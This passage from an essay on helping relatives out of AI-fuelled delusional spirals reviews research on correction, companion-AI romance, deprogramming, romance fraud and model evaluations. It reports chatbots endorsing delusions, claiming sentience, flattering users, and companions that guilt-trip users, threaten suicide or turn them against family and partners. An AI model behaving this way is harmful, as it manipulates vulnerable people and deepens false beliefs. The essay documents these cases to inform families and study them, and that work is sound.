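But the political research is an imperfect guide, because Kahan's theory is about keeping one's place in a group. Brooks had no group of fellow believers, and his belief damaged his standing with his sons and his employer. He stood to lose a private view of himself, and hardly anyone has tested how the risk of such a loss affects the way people weigh evidence.

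James's recovery fits either account. He was reading about another man's mistake, so at first he had nothing of his own to defend. The article also showed him that ChatGPT had told a stranger much the same things, which made its praise weaker evidence. A researcher could separate these explanations by showing believers a flaw in their own theory, disguised as a flaw in someone else's, and asking them to judge it.

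### The backfire effect

Relatives often hear that they should never contradict a believer, because contradiction strengthens the belief. Much of the scientific support for this comes from *When Corrections Fail* (2010), in which the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler gave students mock news articles containing a misleading claim. Some articles also included a correction. One correction stated that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion of 2003. About a third of conservatives who read the article without the correction believed that Iraq had such weapons, compared with nearly two thirds of those who read it with the correction. Nyhan and Reifler called this a backfire effect.

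The researchers also found that a correction backfired when it addressed a claim that tax cuts had raised government revenue. But the Iraq result did not recur in their second experiment, which worded the question differently, and a correction about stem-cell research did not backfire among liberals. The samples were also small. The paper reported that corrections sometimes backfire, but many later accounts left out that qualification.

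Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter's *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019) was a much larger test, covering 52 political issues and more than 10,000 people. They chose divisive subjects on which backfire seemed most likely, but found no correction that caused it. The two pairs of researchers also worked together on a study, published in 2020, of corrections to claims by Donald Trump. The corrections made his supporters' beliefs more accurate but didn't lower their opinion of him. This may be the more useful result for families, since a person can likewise accept that a chatbot was wrong about one thing and remain devoted to it.

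Nyhan has since changed the emphasis of his work. In a 2021 review, *Why the backfire effect does not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, he concluded that corrections usually make beliefs at least somewhat more accurate. But the improvement often fades, or politicians and the media overwhelm it by repeating the false claim, as a chatbot can in a spiral.

One objection to the failed replications is that most people do not care deeply about most political issues, so participants had little to defend. In *Confronting Core Issues*, Velez and Liu (2024) therefore asked each participant which issue mattered to them and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, write counterarguments to that person's position. Velez later wrote in *The Fairest Test* that he had expected the experiments to do justice to the theory of motivated reasoning he was trained in. Calm counterarguments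 made people less certain, even about the issues they cared about most, but vitriolic ones pushed them further towards their original view.

The advice never to contradict a believer is therefore too strong, at least for beliefs outside mental illness. A calm, specific correction seldom strengthens a belief and often weakens it a little, but contempt can do real damage. A relative who argues every day may also drive the person away, even if the belief gets no stronger. None of these experiments measured how corrections affected relationships, and they deliberately excluded delusions in acutely ill people, the case that worries clinicians most.

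### Beliefs that matter more

If identity protects a belief, correction should work less well on people who say the belief is important to them. The best evidence comes from experiments in which people discussed conspiracy theories with an AI. According to MIT Sloan's summary of the original 2024 experiments, the dialogues were less successful with people who considered the theory central to their worldview, but still had an effect.

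Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, put numbers on this. They asked 2,193 Americans how important a conspiracy theory was to their beliefs or understanding of the world, on a scale from 0 to 8. In the first of two experiments, 320 of the people who received factual counterarguments rated it 6 or higher. Their belief fell by 8.0 points out of 100, compared with 10.9 among everyone who had the standard dialogue. The second experiment had a control group that talked to the AI about something else, such as cats and dogs:

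| How important the theory was to the person | Fall in belief compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Below 6 out of 8 | 14.7 points |
| 6 out of 8 or higher | 9.8 points |

The effect was a third smaller among people with more at stake, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the data leaned towards no difference. The safest reading is that having more at stake may weaken correction somewhat but does not block it. How sure people were beforehand made no detectable difference either.

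The same data offer a rough test of Kahan's idea that people defend beliefs to stay close to their group. Costello and colleagues asked participants how many friends and relatives had said they agreed with the theory. In the quarter who reported the most agreement, the dialogue still lowered belief by 7.3 points compared with the control group. Having previously heard counterarguments that seemed unconvincing did predict a smaller effect, which suggests that a relative's poor argument may make the belief harder to change later, even if it does not strengthen it at the time.

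We can't assume these findings apply to spirals. Someone can think it extremely important that the CIA killed President Kennedy without the theory being part of how they see themselves. If they are wrong, they have misunderstood an event, whereas Brooks would lose the place in history he thought he had. The importance question measures how much of a person's picture of the world depends on a belief, but the part that concerns their picture of themselves remains untested.

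### Lowering the threat

Self-affirmation is one way to make a correction less threatening. The person first writes for a few minutes about a value that matters to them but is unrelated to the disputed belief, such as being a good parent. The idea is that people who feel secure about themselves in one area find it easier to accept being wrong in another. In an early set of experiments, Geoffrey Cohen, Joshua Aronson and Claude Steele (2000) found that people who had done this exercise were less biased when judging evidence against their views on subjects such as capital punishment.

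Self-affirmation has had modest effects in health. Tracy Epton and colleagues (2015) combined experiments in which people read unwelcome information about their own habits, such as smoking. Self-affirmation made people more accepting of the message by 0.17 standard deviations and changed their later behaviour by 0.32. In politics it has mostly failed. Benjamin Lyons and colleagues (2022) brought together work by several research teams, which consistently found little effect across different exercises and outcomes, including factual beliefs and conspiracy beliefs.

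Chatbots in spirals make matters worse by endlessly praising the person for the belief in question. A relative who reminds a man that his sons need him is offering something closer to the affirmation the researchers had in mind. The reminder is kind whether or not it changes his mind, but the political trials give little reason to expect that it will make him accept a correction.

Deep canvassing has a better record. A canvasser knocks on a door, asks for the voter's opinion and listens without judging it. The two then exchange stories, for example about being treated badly for being different, and the canvasser invites the voter to connect that experience with the issue. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested this in Miami in 2015 with 501 voters, some of whom talked about recycling instead, for comparison. A conversation of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people,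 and the effect lasted at least three months.

Later trials found smaller effects. Kalla and Broockman (2020) reported three experiments in which 230 canvassers spoke to 6,869 voters about unauthorized immigrants or transgender people. In the first, the conversations reduced hostile attitudes slightly, by 0.08 standard deviations, for at least four months. Conversations that were otherwise identical but contained only arguments had no effect.

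Costello and colleagues found almost the reverse. When they told the AI to persuade people without evidence or reasoning, it relied much more on stories and appeals to empathy, and belief in the conspiracy theory fell by only 3.8 points. Removing the friendliness mattered far less. Belief fell by 11.9 points when the researchers presented the conversation as a debate, and by 9.1 when they warned people that the AI would try to change their minds. Neither drop was detectably different from the one after the standard dialogue, although the experiment was too small to pick up modest differences.

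The two sets of results probably conflict because they concern different things. Deep canvassing changes how people feel about a group, which no single fact settles, whereas a conspiracy theory is a claim about what happened. Brooks's belief that he had broken encryption was also a factual claim and needed a factual answer. His belief that he was finally someone important was closer to the attitudes canvassers deal with. A helper might therefore need evidence for the first belief and patient listening for the second, but nobody has tried combining them on a belief formed with an AI. Canvassers also have the advantage of being strangers who have never argued with the voter.

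### Shame, grief and what people want to keep

Former believers describe losing the role as a fall. Brooks told The Hustle that he went from "thinking I was a world-saving genius" to learning that he had been living in a delusion, and called it "a pretty far crash". People in the Stanford interviews used words such as "stupid" when asked about themselves afterwards. Etienne Brisson, who founded the Human Line Project, says his uncle is recovering but still deeply ashamed. Brisson thinks it helps such people to meet others who are clearly not crazy or dumb.

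For people who loved the chatbot, or someone it had invented, losing the belief is also a bereavement. At the beach, Small asked ChatGPT why nobody had come. It apologized in a generic voice, not that of Solara, the persona she knew, and said that what it had led her to expect was not true. She told Michigan Public (2026) that she felt "absolute panic and then grief and frustration". Moments later the chatbot was Solara again, with a new explanation. Small went on believing for another month, even though the source she trusted most had corrected her accurately when the evidence was plainest. Solara had offered her something in place of what she was losing, which the correction had not done.

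People can feel this kind of grief without holding a false belief. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) examines posts by users of Character.AI, a companion AI service, some of whom grieved intensely when a chatbot became inaccessible. In 552 posts, users were ashamed of their private conversations or dreaded someone finding them. A person who expects that much embarrassment has a reason to hide any doubts, even from relatives who would be glad to hear them.

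Many people also want to keep something from the experience. One of the Stanford interviewees would not give up chatbots because they were "too productive with them". Nicholls thought that he was healing for the first time in his life, and talking about his childhood may have helped him even though his invention failed. A relative could agree that it helped without accepting his other beliefs.

Families can find it hard to hear someone talk about a chatbot with reverence. Dex, whose marriage ended after his wife's spiral, told NPR that the most difficult members of the support group are those who have recently left a spiral and still talk this way. He has also learned from them that a spiral can make a person feel important and "intimately heard", and he wonders whether he failed to give his wife that.

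## Isolation and distrust of outsiders

Relatives can help, whether they argue or listen, only if the person still talks to them and takes them seriously. A long relationship with an AI can undermine both. Isolation removes the people who would object to a belief, while distrust leads the person to ignore their objections or even count them as support for it. The two often go together, since people avoid relatives they distrust, but they need different remedies. More contact may help someone who is only isolated but may do nothing for someone who has already explained away whatever the relatives will say.

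### How criticism stops counting

Suppose a woman is 80% sure that she and a chatbot have designed a better battery. Her brother, who knows some chemistry, tells her that it won't work. How far this should change her mind depends on how likely she thought he was to object if the design worked and if it didn't. If she thinks he is fair, she might expect him to object to 90% of designs that fail and 30% of designs that work. His objection is then three times as likely if the battery fails, so her odds that it works should drop from 4:1 to 4:3, which lowers her confidence from 80% to about 57%.

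If she thinks her brother is jealous and would object to anything she made, his objection is equally likely whether or not the battery works, so it gives her no evidence. The chatbot can make this worse by predicting the objection. Suppose it has told her that families resent a real breakthrough more than a failure. She now thinks her brother is more likely to object if the battery works, so his objection makes her more confident that it does.

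| What she believes about her brother | Chance he objects if it works | Chance he objects if it fails | Her conviction if he objects | Her conviction if he approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He is fair | 30% | 90% | 57% | 97% |
| He is jealous of anything she does | 90% | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| He is most jealous of real success | 90% | 60% | 86% | 50% |

If the person in the last row counts her brother's objections as evidence for the battery, she would have to count his approval as evidence against it to be consistent. If she counts both in the battery's favour, neither response can weaken her belief.

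The woman may be weighing the evidence correctly but starting from a false belief about her brother, so that belief is the one to correct first. Relatives who confront her together could make things worse. In the last row of the table, five relatives who objected separately would raise her confidence from 80% to 97%. She would learn more from a source she can't accuse of jealousy, such as a stranger or a laboratory test. Gemini was such a source for Brooks, who had no reason to think it envied him.

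Nobody has measured how often people in spirals reason like this, but some cases fit. One is the user whose chatbot claimed that unnamed others had worked to suppress the user's discovery. Another comes from *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2026), which collected written answers from 311 South Korean psychiatrists. One psychiatrist described a patient who had told ChatGPT only about the symptoms the patient accepted having. ChatGPT suggested a different diagnosis from the one the patient's own psychiatrist had made, and the patient stopped trusting the psychiatrist, whose diagnosis turned out to be right.

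### How companion AIs affect other relationships

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people, nearly all aged 18 to 25, who had been in a romantic relationship with a companion AI. Most also shared excerpts from their chats. Several companions asked for care. One woman told her companion every morning that she loved him, and he kept asking whether she really did. When a man mentioned that he was tired of studying, his companion replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved.

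Some companions also made it harder to leave. A woman who had planned to delete the app after her exams had second thoughts during the farewell conversation. When another woman tried to break up with a possessive companion, it threatened suicide, which frightened her even though she knew it was not a real person.

Companions also commented on the people in users' lives. When one woman's parents did not want her to go to a concert, her companion told her they might not understand how precious the experience was to her. Another woman said her companion always took her side against her boyfriend. A third woman's companion expressed so much suspicion of her boyfriend that she began calling him her "boy best friend". When she travelled to his city, the companion sent her messages such as "I could be better".

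The remark about the parents is mild and may even be true. But it gives the user a reason to discount what their parents say next, much as the belief that a brother is jealous gives a reason to discount what he says.

Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, describe what these relationships displaced for the same 16 people. One woman stopped joining calls with her friends and spent her evenings texting her AI companion until she fell asleep. Another skipped classes to chat. A third said she had become less interested in talking to her boyfriend, whom she called "probably the biggest victim". Five of the seven people who broke up with their companions went back to them.

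People can also keep their friends but hide the AI relationship from them. One man, whose artist friends strongly oppose AI, told them he didn't use it. He hated lying to them but could not stop. Another participant said the worst part was that "you can't tell anyone", because people would call you crazy. Friends and relatives can't question a belief they don't know about, and those who mock AI relationships may hear less about them.

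Teenagers' accounts in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) suggest that guilt can have a similar effect. Some users felt guilty about leaving the chatbot or pursuing relationships offline, as if they were betraying it. One wrote that it had become harder for real people to meet their expectations.

Most of these people did not hold the kind of false belief found in spirals. But four of the 16 either wondered whether they would one day share a reality with their companion, in this life or after death, or firmly believed they would. One man imagined waking up in his companion's arms after he died.

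Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design these products to hold on to users. The chats show the behaviour but not its cause. The companion that threatened suicide was a character that another user had based on a possessive man in a book, so company policy does not fully explain its possessiveness. The sample was small and included people the researchers had approached because they had posted online about their relationships.

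Many participants were lonely before they started, so the interviews can't show how much of their isolation the AI caused. Surveys have the same problem, because lonely people may use companion AI more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the evidence mixed, and notes that some studies link heavy use of companion AI to loneliness, emotional dependence and less contact with other people. Chen and Hiniker also cite a randomized trial by Jiaming Jiang and colleagues, which found that a relationship with a companion AI took time and energy away from human relationships, but only in some groups.

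### Whether people come to prefer AI support

Talking to an AI about personal matters can change whom people want to talk to next. In two experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with a human participant they did not know. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

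Most of this gap seems to come from the human conversations rather than from AI drawing people away from human support. Based on the group sizes in the paper, about 68% of the people who talked to the AI had already preferred an AI, so their preferences barely changed. Among those who talked to a person, the share preferring an AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%. One reason may be that they found the stranger much less judgemental than they had expected. The before-and-after comparison is rough because the second question was about a future experience and every participant talked to someone.

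Shi and colleagues found clearer evidence of a shift towards AI in a month-long study they ran with OpenAI. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. Participants could say they would discuss personal issues with an AI, a human or both.

| Topic of the daily conversations | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
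|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything they liked | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Preferences hardly changed in the impersonal group, so personal conversation appears to matter more than daily use alone. The personal group's shift was modest, though, and more than 70% of its members would still choose a human. The researchers asked only about preferences, so nobody knows whether participants actually confided less in friends.

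Chatbots can also help people talk to each other. A psychiatrist told Kim and colleagues about a patient who had rarely confided in anyone. After using a chatbot, the patient spoke more openly in treatment and, with the chatbot's help, tried new ways of behaving with others. Another patient came to the clinic on an AI's advice. But other psychiatrists had patients who spent most of the day with a chatbot, or who said that it understood them better than their families did. These are brief recollections, so they don't show which outcome is more common.

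One person can experience both. The woman who stopped joining calls with her friends also told Chen and Hiniker that her companion's pep talks later gave her the confidence to make many good friends at college. A family that noticed only the missed calls might have tried to end a relationship that later helped her. For an outsider, whether someone still tells anyone else what they discuss with an AI may matter more than how many hours they spend with it.

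### Leaving high-control groups

Families have faced both isolation and distrust before, when relatives joined groups that controlled much of their members' lives. In the 1970s, many American parents thought such groups had brainwashed their children. Some hired deprogrammers, who ended the isolation by taking the member away from the group, often by force. They then tried to overcome the distrust by arguing against the group's teachings until the member renounced the group.

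Most recruits left without outside intervention. The sociologist Eileen Barker followed people who had attended two-day retreats held by the Unification Church (the "Moonies"). Fewer than a quarter joined for more than a week, and only 5% were full-time members a year later. So most of those who joined had probably left, or at least given up full-time membership, within a year.

This makes it hard to judge how well deprogramming worked. David Bromley, another sociologist, studied deprogrammings of Unification Church members and found that about 60% ended with the member leaving. Most of the successes involved people who had only recently joined or were already starting to leave. If most new recruits leave anyway, a deprogrammer who works mainly with them will appear successful even if the method does nothing.

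Two other sources link the outcome to length of membership, but neither settles the question. *Coercive persuasion (brainwashing), religious cults, and deprogramming*, based on interviews with 50 members and former members, found that length of membership differed significantly among people who returned to their groups after deprogramming, people who left after it, and people who left without it. In a 1982 survey of 94 parents, mostly readers troubled by such groups, the children who had left had been members for an average of 28 months, compared with 82 months for those still inside. But people who stay build up more months simply by staying, so this difference doesn't prove that long membership makes leaving harder.

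In the same survey, 23 of 62 people abducted by deprogrammers went back to their groups, and 6 of those 23 later left on their own. Some parents thought their desperation had moved a child to come home after a deprogramming failed. Others said the attempt had badly damaged their relationship with their child. One son's group treated him as a hero for resisting his parents' attempt to discredit it.

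The case against coercion holds regardless of how often it fails. Deprogrammers abducted and confined adults because of their beliefs, which Bromley called "unprecedented in American religious history". The 50 interviews also produced no evidence of insanity or mental illness in the legal sense, which weakens any claim that these adults could not decide for themselves.

By the late 1980s, lawsuits had made abduction risky, and many deprogrammers had begun calling themselves exit counsellors. *Exit Counseling and the Decline of Deprogramming* traces this change, which had almost ended forced removals in North America by the early 1990s. An exit counsellor meets a member who has agreed to talk, gives them information the group has withheld, and helps them reconnect with their earlier life. The member can leave at any time, although some early meetings were held in remote cabins that were hard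 to leave. The published success rates come mostly from forced removals or combine the two methods, so they don't establish whether exit counselling works better. But exit counselling avoids abduction, and someone who has agreed to talk has less reason to see the conversation as an attack.

Unlike a high-control group, a chatbot has no group of believers around it. Someone who leaves a high-control group may lose friends, work and a home at once, and the group may try to win them back. A person in a spiral may have no fellow believers to lose, which should make leaving easier, although some belong to online communities that share their beliefs. But living with other members also exposes people to broken promises, menial work and hypocrisy, and parents in the survey named such disappointments among the reasons their children left. A chatbot that is always patient gives its user fewer reasons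 of this kind. The chatbot is also usually on the person's phone, so removing them from a building does not end their access to it.

### Warnings to victims of romance fraud

Romance fraud resembles an AI relationship in other respects. The victim usually talks to a single partner, in private and through a screen, and may hide the relationship from family. The fraudster pretends to love the victim and then asks for money, so banks and police can see the payments even when the victim says nothing. Families in AI cases often lack this advantage.

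Outsiders struggle to interrupt the relationship between a romance fraudster and a victim. For *Combating romance fraud* (2025), the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, examined 60 confirmed cases at six banks and payment firms. In 42% of the cases, victims misled the staff who questioned them, often under the fraudster's influence. Some claimed to have met the fraudster in person, and one supplied forged documents to justify a payment. This deception keeps outsiders from learning enough to object.

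Asking questions does not help if nobody challenges the answers. Staff at one firm spoke to a victim four times without recognizing the fraud. The victim told them about sending cryptocurrency to Iraq for a "partner" in the military who supposedly could not be paid any other way. Staff saw screenshots of the conversation and approved the payment. Another firm relied on scripted chat messages, and nearly all of its cases in the review went badly.

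The more successful staff helped victims check the story for themselves. They suggested searching online for other copies of the supposed partner's photograph and helped with checks that disproved false claims. One employee sent a victim accounts of similar frauds and asked the victim to compare them with the relationship. In a later call, the victim confirmed the suspicion, and the bank prevented further losses. Like James when he read about Brooks, the victim could notice the resemblance without having to trust the person who shared the story.

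Persistence helped in some cases. One firm called a victim 11 times over six weeks. But repeated contact could also fail, and firms told the FCA that police visits did not always end the fraudster's influence. One firm eventually closed a victim's account, which stopped payments from that account but not necessarily the relationship. The review covered only cases in which the fraudster had already obtained money, so it can't show how often interventions succeed.

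Sometimes the institution ignored the outsider's warning. A father told his child's bank about the fraud and the child's vulnerability, but the bank did nothing. The fraud continued for nearly 18 months and cost £121,000. Some firms had been reluctant to act on reports from relatives because the relatives were not authorized to deal with the account. The FCA now tells firms that contacting a relative may be appropriate even without formal authorization when there are signs of fraud or coercion.

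Project Sunbird, in Western Australia, provides figures on a much simpler intervention. From 2013, police used financial records to find people who were sending money to Benin, Ghana, Nigeria, Sierra Leone or Togo and looked like fraud victims. The state's consumer protection agency then wrote to them. The first letter was addressed to the household and warned of a possible scam. People who kept sending money received a second letter, addressed to them by name. Many were victims of romance fraud, and others of investment, lottery or inheritance fraud.

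The criminologist Cassandra Cross (2015), in *How to tackle cyber crime before people even know they're a victim*, reported the early results. Of the people who received 1,969 first letters between March 2013 and July 2014, about 66% stopped sending money and another 14% sent less. Of those who received a second letter, 44% stopped. WA ScamNet's *2015 Scams Review*, from the agency's fraud service, gives higher figures for the following year and shows how many people started paying again:

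| 2014–15 | Stopped in the three months after the letter | Still stopped when monitored later |
|---|---|---|
| First letter | 78% | 72% |
| Second letter | 62% | 50% |

By these figures, about one in thirteen of those who stopped after a first letter had started again, compared with about one in five of those who stopped after a second. The people who needed a second letter had already ignored one warning, which probably explains why fewer of them stopped and more went back.

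The results are encouraging for such a cheap measure, but they probably overstate what the letters achieved. The agency had no comparison group of suspected victims who weren't sent a letter, and some people would have stopped anyway. Police were also tracking transfers to only five countries, so someone who started paying through another country would have counted as a success. The figures measure payments rather than beliefs, so they include anyone who stopped only because they had run out of money.

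Cross says that some recipients did not know they were victims, while others already had suspicions, which the letter helped confirm. For both groups, a warning from the authorities was useful information from a source with no obvious reason to be jealous. Victims who kept sending money were harder to persuade. Police planned home visits to 20 people in the town of Broome who had sent a total of $76,684 to Africa, according to SBS's *Broome scam victims 'need convincing'*. WA ScamNet's *Project Sunbird* describes a victim who promised in a court undertaking to stop collecting other people's money for the scheme, then broke the promise.

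A false identity is usually the weakest part of a romance fraud, because little of the relationship is left once the victim learns that the photograph belongs to someone else. People who love a companion AI generally know what it is, so they have no false identity to discover. One man told Chen and Hiniker that he and his companion both knew she was virtual, but he still felt that she existed.

A fraudster also intends to deceive, whereas a chatbot may have no intentions at all. A relative who says the AI is manipulating the user for money may be making a claim that neither person can check, and a user who thinks the claim is wrong will trust the relative less. The relative can more easily defend the narrower claim that the company earns more when people keep talking.

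A company can change what its chatbot says, whereas a bank can't change what a fraudster tells a victim. But users can distrust the changed version too. One woman's companion, which ran on Claude, had told her that if a Claude ever turned cold towards her, she should answer, "You're not my Claude." After a safety update, the companion began refusing intimate conversation and would no longer promise to love her forever, and she accused it of being dishonest.

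## Removing, replacing or contradicting the AI

The safety update that upset this woman worked by changing her AI companion. Other interventions also act on the AI rather than the person. A relative can delete an app, a company can retire a model or make it more cautious, and a user can take the same question to a different chatbot. These steps are often easier than changing someone's mind directly, but the person may still hold the belief after the AI has gone or changed.

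### Separation in shared delusions

Separation means ending or sharply reducing a person's contact with the source that sustains a belief. Psychiatrists know it best as a treatment for folie à deux, in which one person (the primary) passes a delusion to someone close to them (the secondary). Two French psychiatrists published the classic account in 1877. In it, the secondary is not otherwise psychotic and soon loses the delusion once the two are apart.

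Later case reports are less encouraging. Arnone, Patel and Tan (2006), in *The nosological significance of Folie à Deux*, reviewed 42 cases from 1993 to 2005, nearly all of them between spouses or close relatives. Doctors separated 21 of the 42 secondaries (the people who took on the other person's delusion) from the primary, but used separation alone for only 8. At least 26 secondaries took medication. Twelve secondaries had another disorder, such as schizophrenia or depression, and Arnone and colleagues suspect that the relationship sometimes only triggered an illness the secondary would have developed anyway.

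These figures show how often each treatment was used, not how often patients recovered. A doctor who prescribes medication at the start can't learn whether separation alone would have been enough. In *Delusions of a Magic Man Shared by Codependent Twin Sisters*, doctors put the sisters in different hospital units and treated both with antipsychotics. The secondary twin improved markedly and the primary twin only slowly, as the classic account predicts, but nobody can tell how much of the secondary twin's improvement came from the drugs.

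*Induced psychotic disorder*, a review of cases published since 1974, comes closest to comparing pairs who were physically separated with pairs who stayed together. The separated pairs had better short-term results, particularly when the person who had taken on the other's delusion was a child. Few of the case reports gave long-term results. Doctors had also chosen which pairs to separate, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

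The way doctors define the disorder also makes separation look more effective than it is. StatPearls (2026), a medical reference work, advises them to consider another diagnosis if the delusion does not disappear after separation, so some cases where separation fails are diagnosed as something else. StatPearls also describes a type in which the secondary resists the delusion for a long time before accepting it, then keeps it after separation. It warns that separation alone may not be enough and can even make the condition worse.

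How this applies to chatbots depends on the user's role. In many spirals, the user brings the first suspicion or theory and the chatbot elaborates on it. That makes the user more like the primary, whom separation seems to help less. Micky Small was closer to a secondary, because ChatGPT invented the soulmate she went to meet. The comparison is loose in either case because a chatbot has no illness to treat.

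### What stays after the AI has gone

Taking a chatbot away stops new confirmations but does not undo the effect of earlier ones. The man in the earlier odds example, who was 90% sure of his discovery, would still be 90% sure on the day his family deleted the app.

Experiments on biased advice show the same problem on a small scale. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) used the tissue-classification task that the pair later adapted to test warnings. In the first experiment, with 169 students, those who saw the AI's labels misclassified an average of 2.2 of the ten images the AI mislabeled, compared with 0.7 among those who worked alone. Students who thought the AI was more accurate copied more of its mistakes. In the second experiment, with 199 people, those who had used the AI kept making its errors after the researchers withdrew the AI.

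In their 2026 experiments, the AI raised the error rate among people who had received no warning by 31 percentage points while it was on and by 18 points after it was turned off. By a rough estimate, nearly three fifths of the effect remained, even though these participants had no emotional interest in the answer. They gave their last answers within minutes, so the experiments can't show whether the bias would have faded by the next day.

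Time may weaken a belief more than removing the AI does. In the experiment on British policy, most of the effect of a single AI conversation faded within months without any correction. A belief that someone has worked on for weeks and found their own reasons for will probably fade more slowly. Joe Alary still believed in his operating system after a stay in a psychiatric ward.

Separating someone from the AI may therefore be most useful as preparation for a correction. If a man's sister disputes his belief and he can't ask the chatbot about it that evening, he won't hear its rebuttal, so her argument has longer to take effect. Nobody has tested this combination on beliefs formed with an AI.

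### Grief, withdrawal and substitutes

Sudden removal can also do harm. Kelly, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, distinguish three reactions. Grief is the pain of losing an AI the person was attached to. Dependency is reliance on it for support or daily coping. Addiction-like use involves preoccupation, loss of control and distress when cutting down. Families may need to respond differently to each, because someone who is grieving may need company, while someone who used a chatbot to get through bad nights needs another way to cope.

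People can have these reactions even when the product still exists. Kelly and colleagues use the term "zombie AI" for a system that remains available after an update substantially changes its personality or responsiveness. They sort such losses by whether the company planned them and whether it warned users. A planned safety update can still be an abrupt loss for users if it arrives without notice.

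The paper's main recommendations are to reduce access gradually, explain why the service is ending, review what the person has gained from it and connect people at high risk with human help. The argument rests largely on an analogy with psychotherapy. In one set of interviews, clients who had agreed with their counsellor to end therapy felt prepared, whereas those whose counsellor had ended it felt disappointed and worried. The paper is conceptual and treats the effects of losing an AI as hypotheses.

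It also deals mainly with AI that supports someone's mental health, and favors some form of continued access over even the best-planned ending. That preference makes less sense when the chatbot confirms a delusion every day, because a gradual reduction prolongs the confirmation. But Kelly and colleagues think sudden loss could be especially dangerous for people with delusional attachments. No evidence yet shows whether a fast or a slow ending is safer for them.

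People can grieve for a machine without being deluded about it. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, recall that owners of Sony's robot dog AIBO held mourning ceremonies in Japan after repair services ended. Users of Replika, a companion AI, described loss and mourning when its maker removed some intimate features in 2023. ChatGPT users reacted similarly in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in the main interface. OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back, then retired it in February 2026. The accounts come from users who chose to write about their distress, so they show that such grief occurs but not how common it is or how long it lasts.

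A user may also feel responsible for the AI. Knox and colleagues reproduce a post by a Replika user who worried about what would happen to his companion if he could no longer talk to her, and feared that deleting his account would erase her. They suggest that designers could write gentler endings. Some versions of the Tamagotchi, a digital pet from the 1990s, grew up, found a partner and left home instead of dying. A farewell of this kind might comfort a user who is fond of a companion AI and knows it is software, but a user who believes it is alive would take the farewell as further evidence.

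Many users have looked for a substitute. *What Is Spiralism?* (TechRepublic, 2026) describes one group of them. The researcher Adele Lopez coined the name Spiralism for a pattern in which chatbots told users similar stories about AI consciousness, hidden knowledge and "The Spiral". Most of the cases that the organization CivAI examined appeared to have started with GPT-4o, but users moved their chatbots' personas to Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok, Claude and other ChatGPT models.

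A persona can be easy to move to another chatbot because much of it is text. The user in the chat logs who kept pasting in a message that preserved a chatbot's personality could have pasted the same message into a competitor's product. The new model might not reproduce the old voice exactly, but the user could correct it.

Posts about Spiralism dropped sharply after GPT-4o's retirement, but TechRepublic reports that about half of the accounts Lopez originally recorded were still active and devoted to the subject. Retirement may have prevented new cases better than it ended existing ones. Posts are a poor measure of belief, since someone can stop writing about an idea and still hold it. Interest may also have been falling for other reasons. Lopez also produced similar behaviour in a small Google model whose training data predated the movement, so users may be able to find a similar persona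 in another model without transferring one from an earlier model.

### A safer model in the same conversation

A company can replace the model and let the relationship continue. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o with GPT-5. Another AI model played the user, opening with one of 14 messages on subjects such as vaccine conspiracies, UFOs or delusions of grandeur. Research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT for 20 turns, then graded each reply for good behaviour, such as pushback, and bad behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion.

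GPT-4o scored about three times as high as GPT-5 for bad behaviour, but GPT-5 was only slightly better on good behaviour and still flattered the user nearly once per turn. The two models recommended outside help about equally often. GPT-4o did so most often in the early turns, while GPT-5 did so increasingly towards the end, when the simulated user was in more trouble. In one conversation, the user claimed to be calling a crisis line, then riding in an ambulance, then arriving at a hospital. GPT-5 responded approvingly and did not question how the user could keep typing throughout.

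A chatbot's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. When accessed through its API, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good in August 2025, and by October the proportions had reversed. A family that tests whether a chatbot is safe may be using a different version two months later.

All these conversations started with no history, so they can't show how a better model behaves when it takes over an old relationship. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested this with real transcripts from 18 users who had reported psychological harm. It used 677 stretches of conversation, each up to 20 messages long. At each user message, a new model received the conversation so far, as if it had written the earlier replies, and produced the next one. GPT-5.1 then judged whether the reply showed a particular behaviour. The table gives the share of replies that did.

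| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Claimed or implied sentience | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots, mostly GPT-4o | 85% | 81% | 28% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 37% | 45% | 30% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62% | 66% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32% | 50% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12% | 27% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1% | 14% | 70% |

The original chatbots look worst partly because the researchers picked stretches in which those chatbots behaved badly. GPT-4o did much better when rerun on the same material, so the rerun is the fairer baseline. Compared with that rerun, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 would have been considerable improvements, Gemini 3.1 Pro made little difference on delusions, and Grok 4.20 was worse.

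Some of the new replies show how readily a model can adopt an existing story. One user had noticed that a remembered event involving a car never happened, and wondered whether it had been an implanted vision. Grok told the user that it had. Another user asked for an optimistic valuation of some inventions, and a Claude model recommended licensing one of them, which had supposedly broken RSA encryption, to governments.

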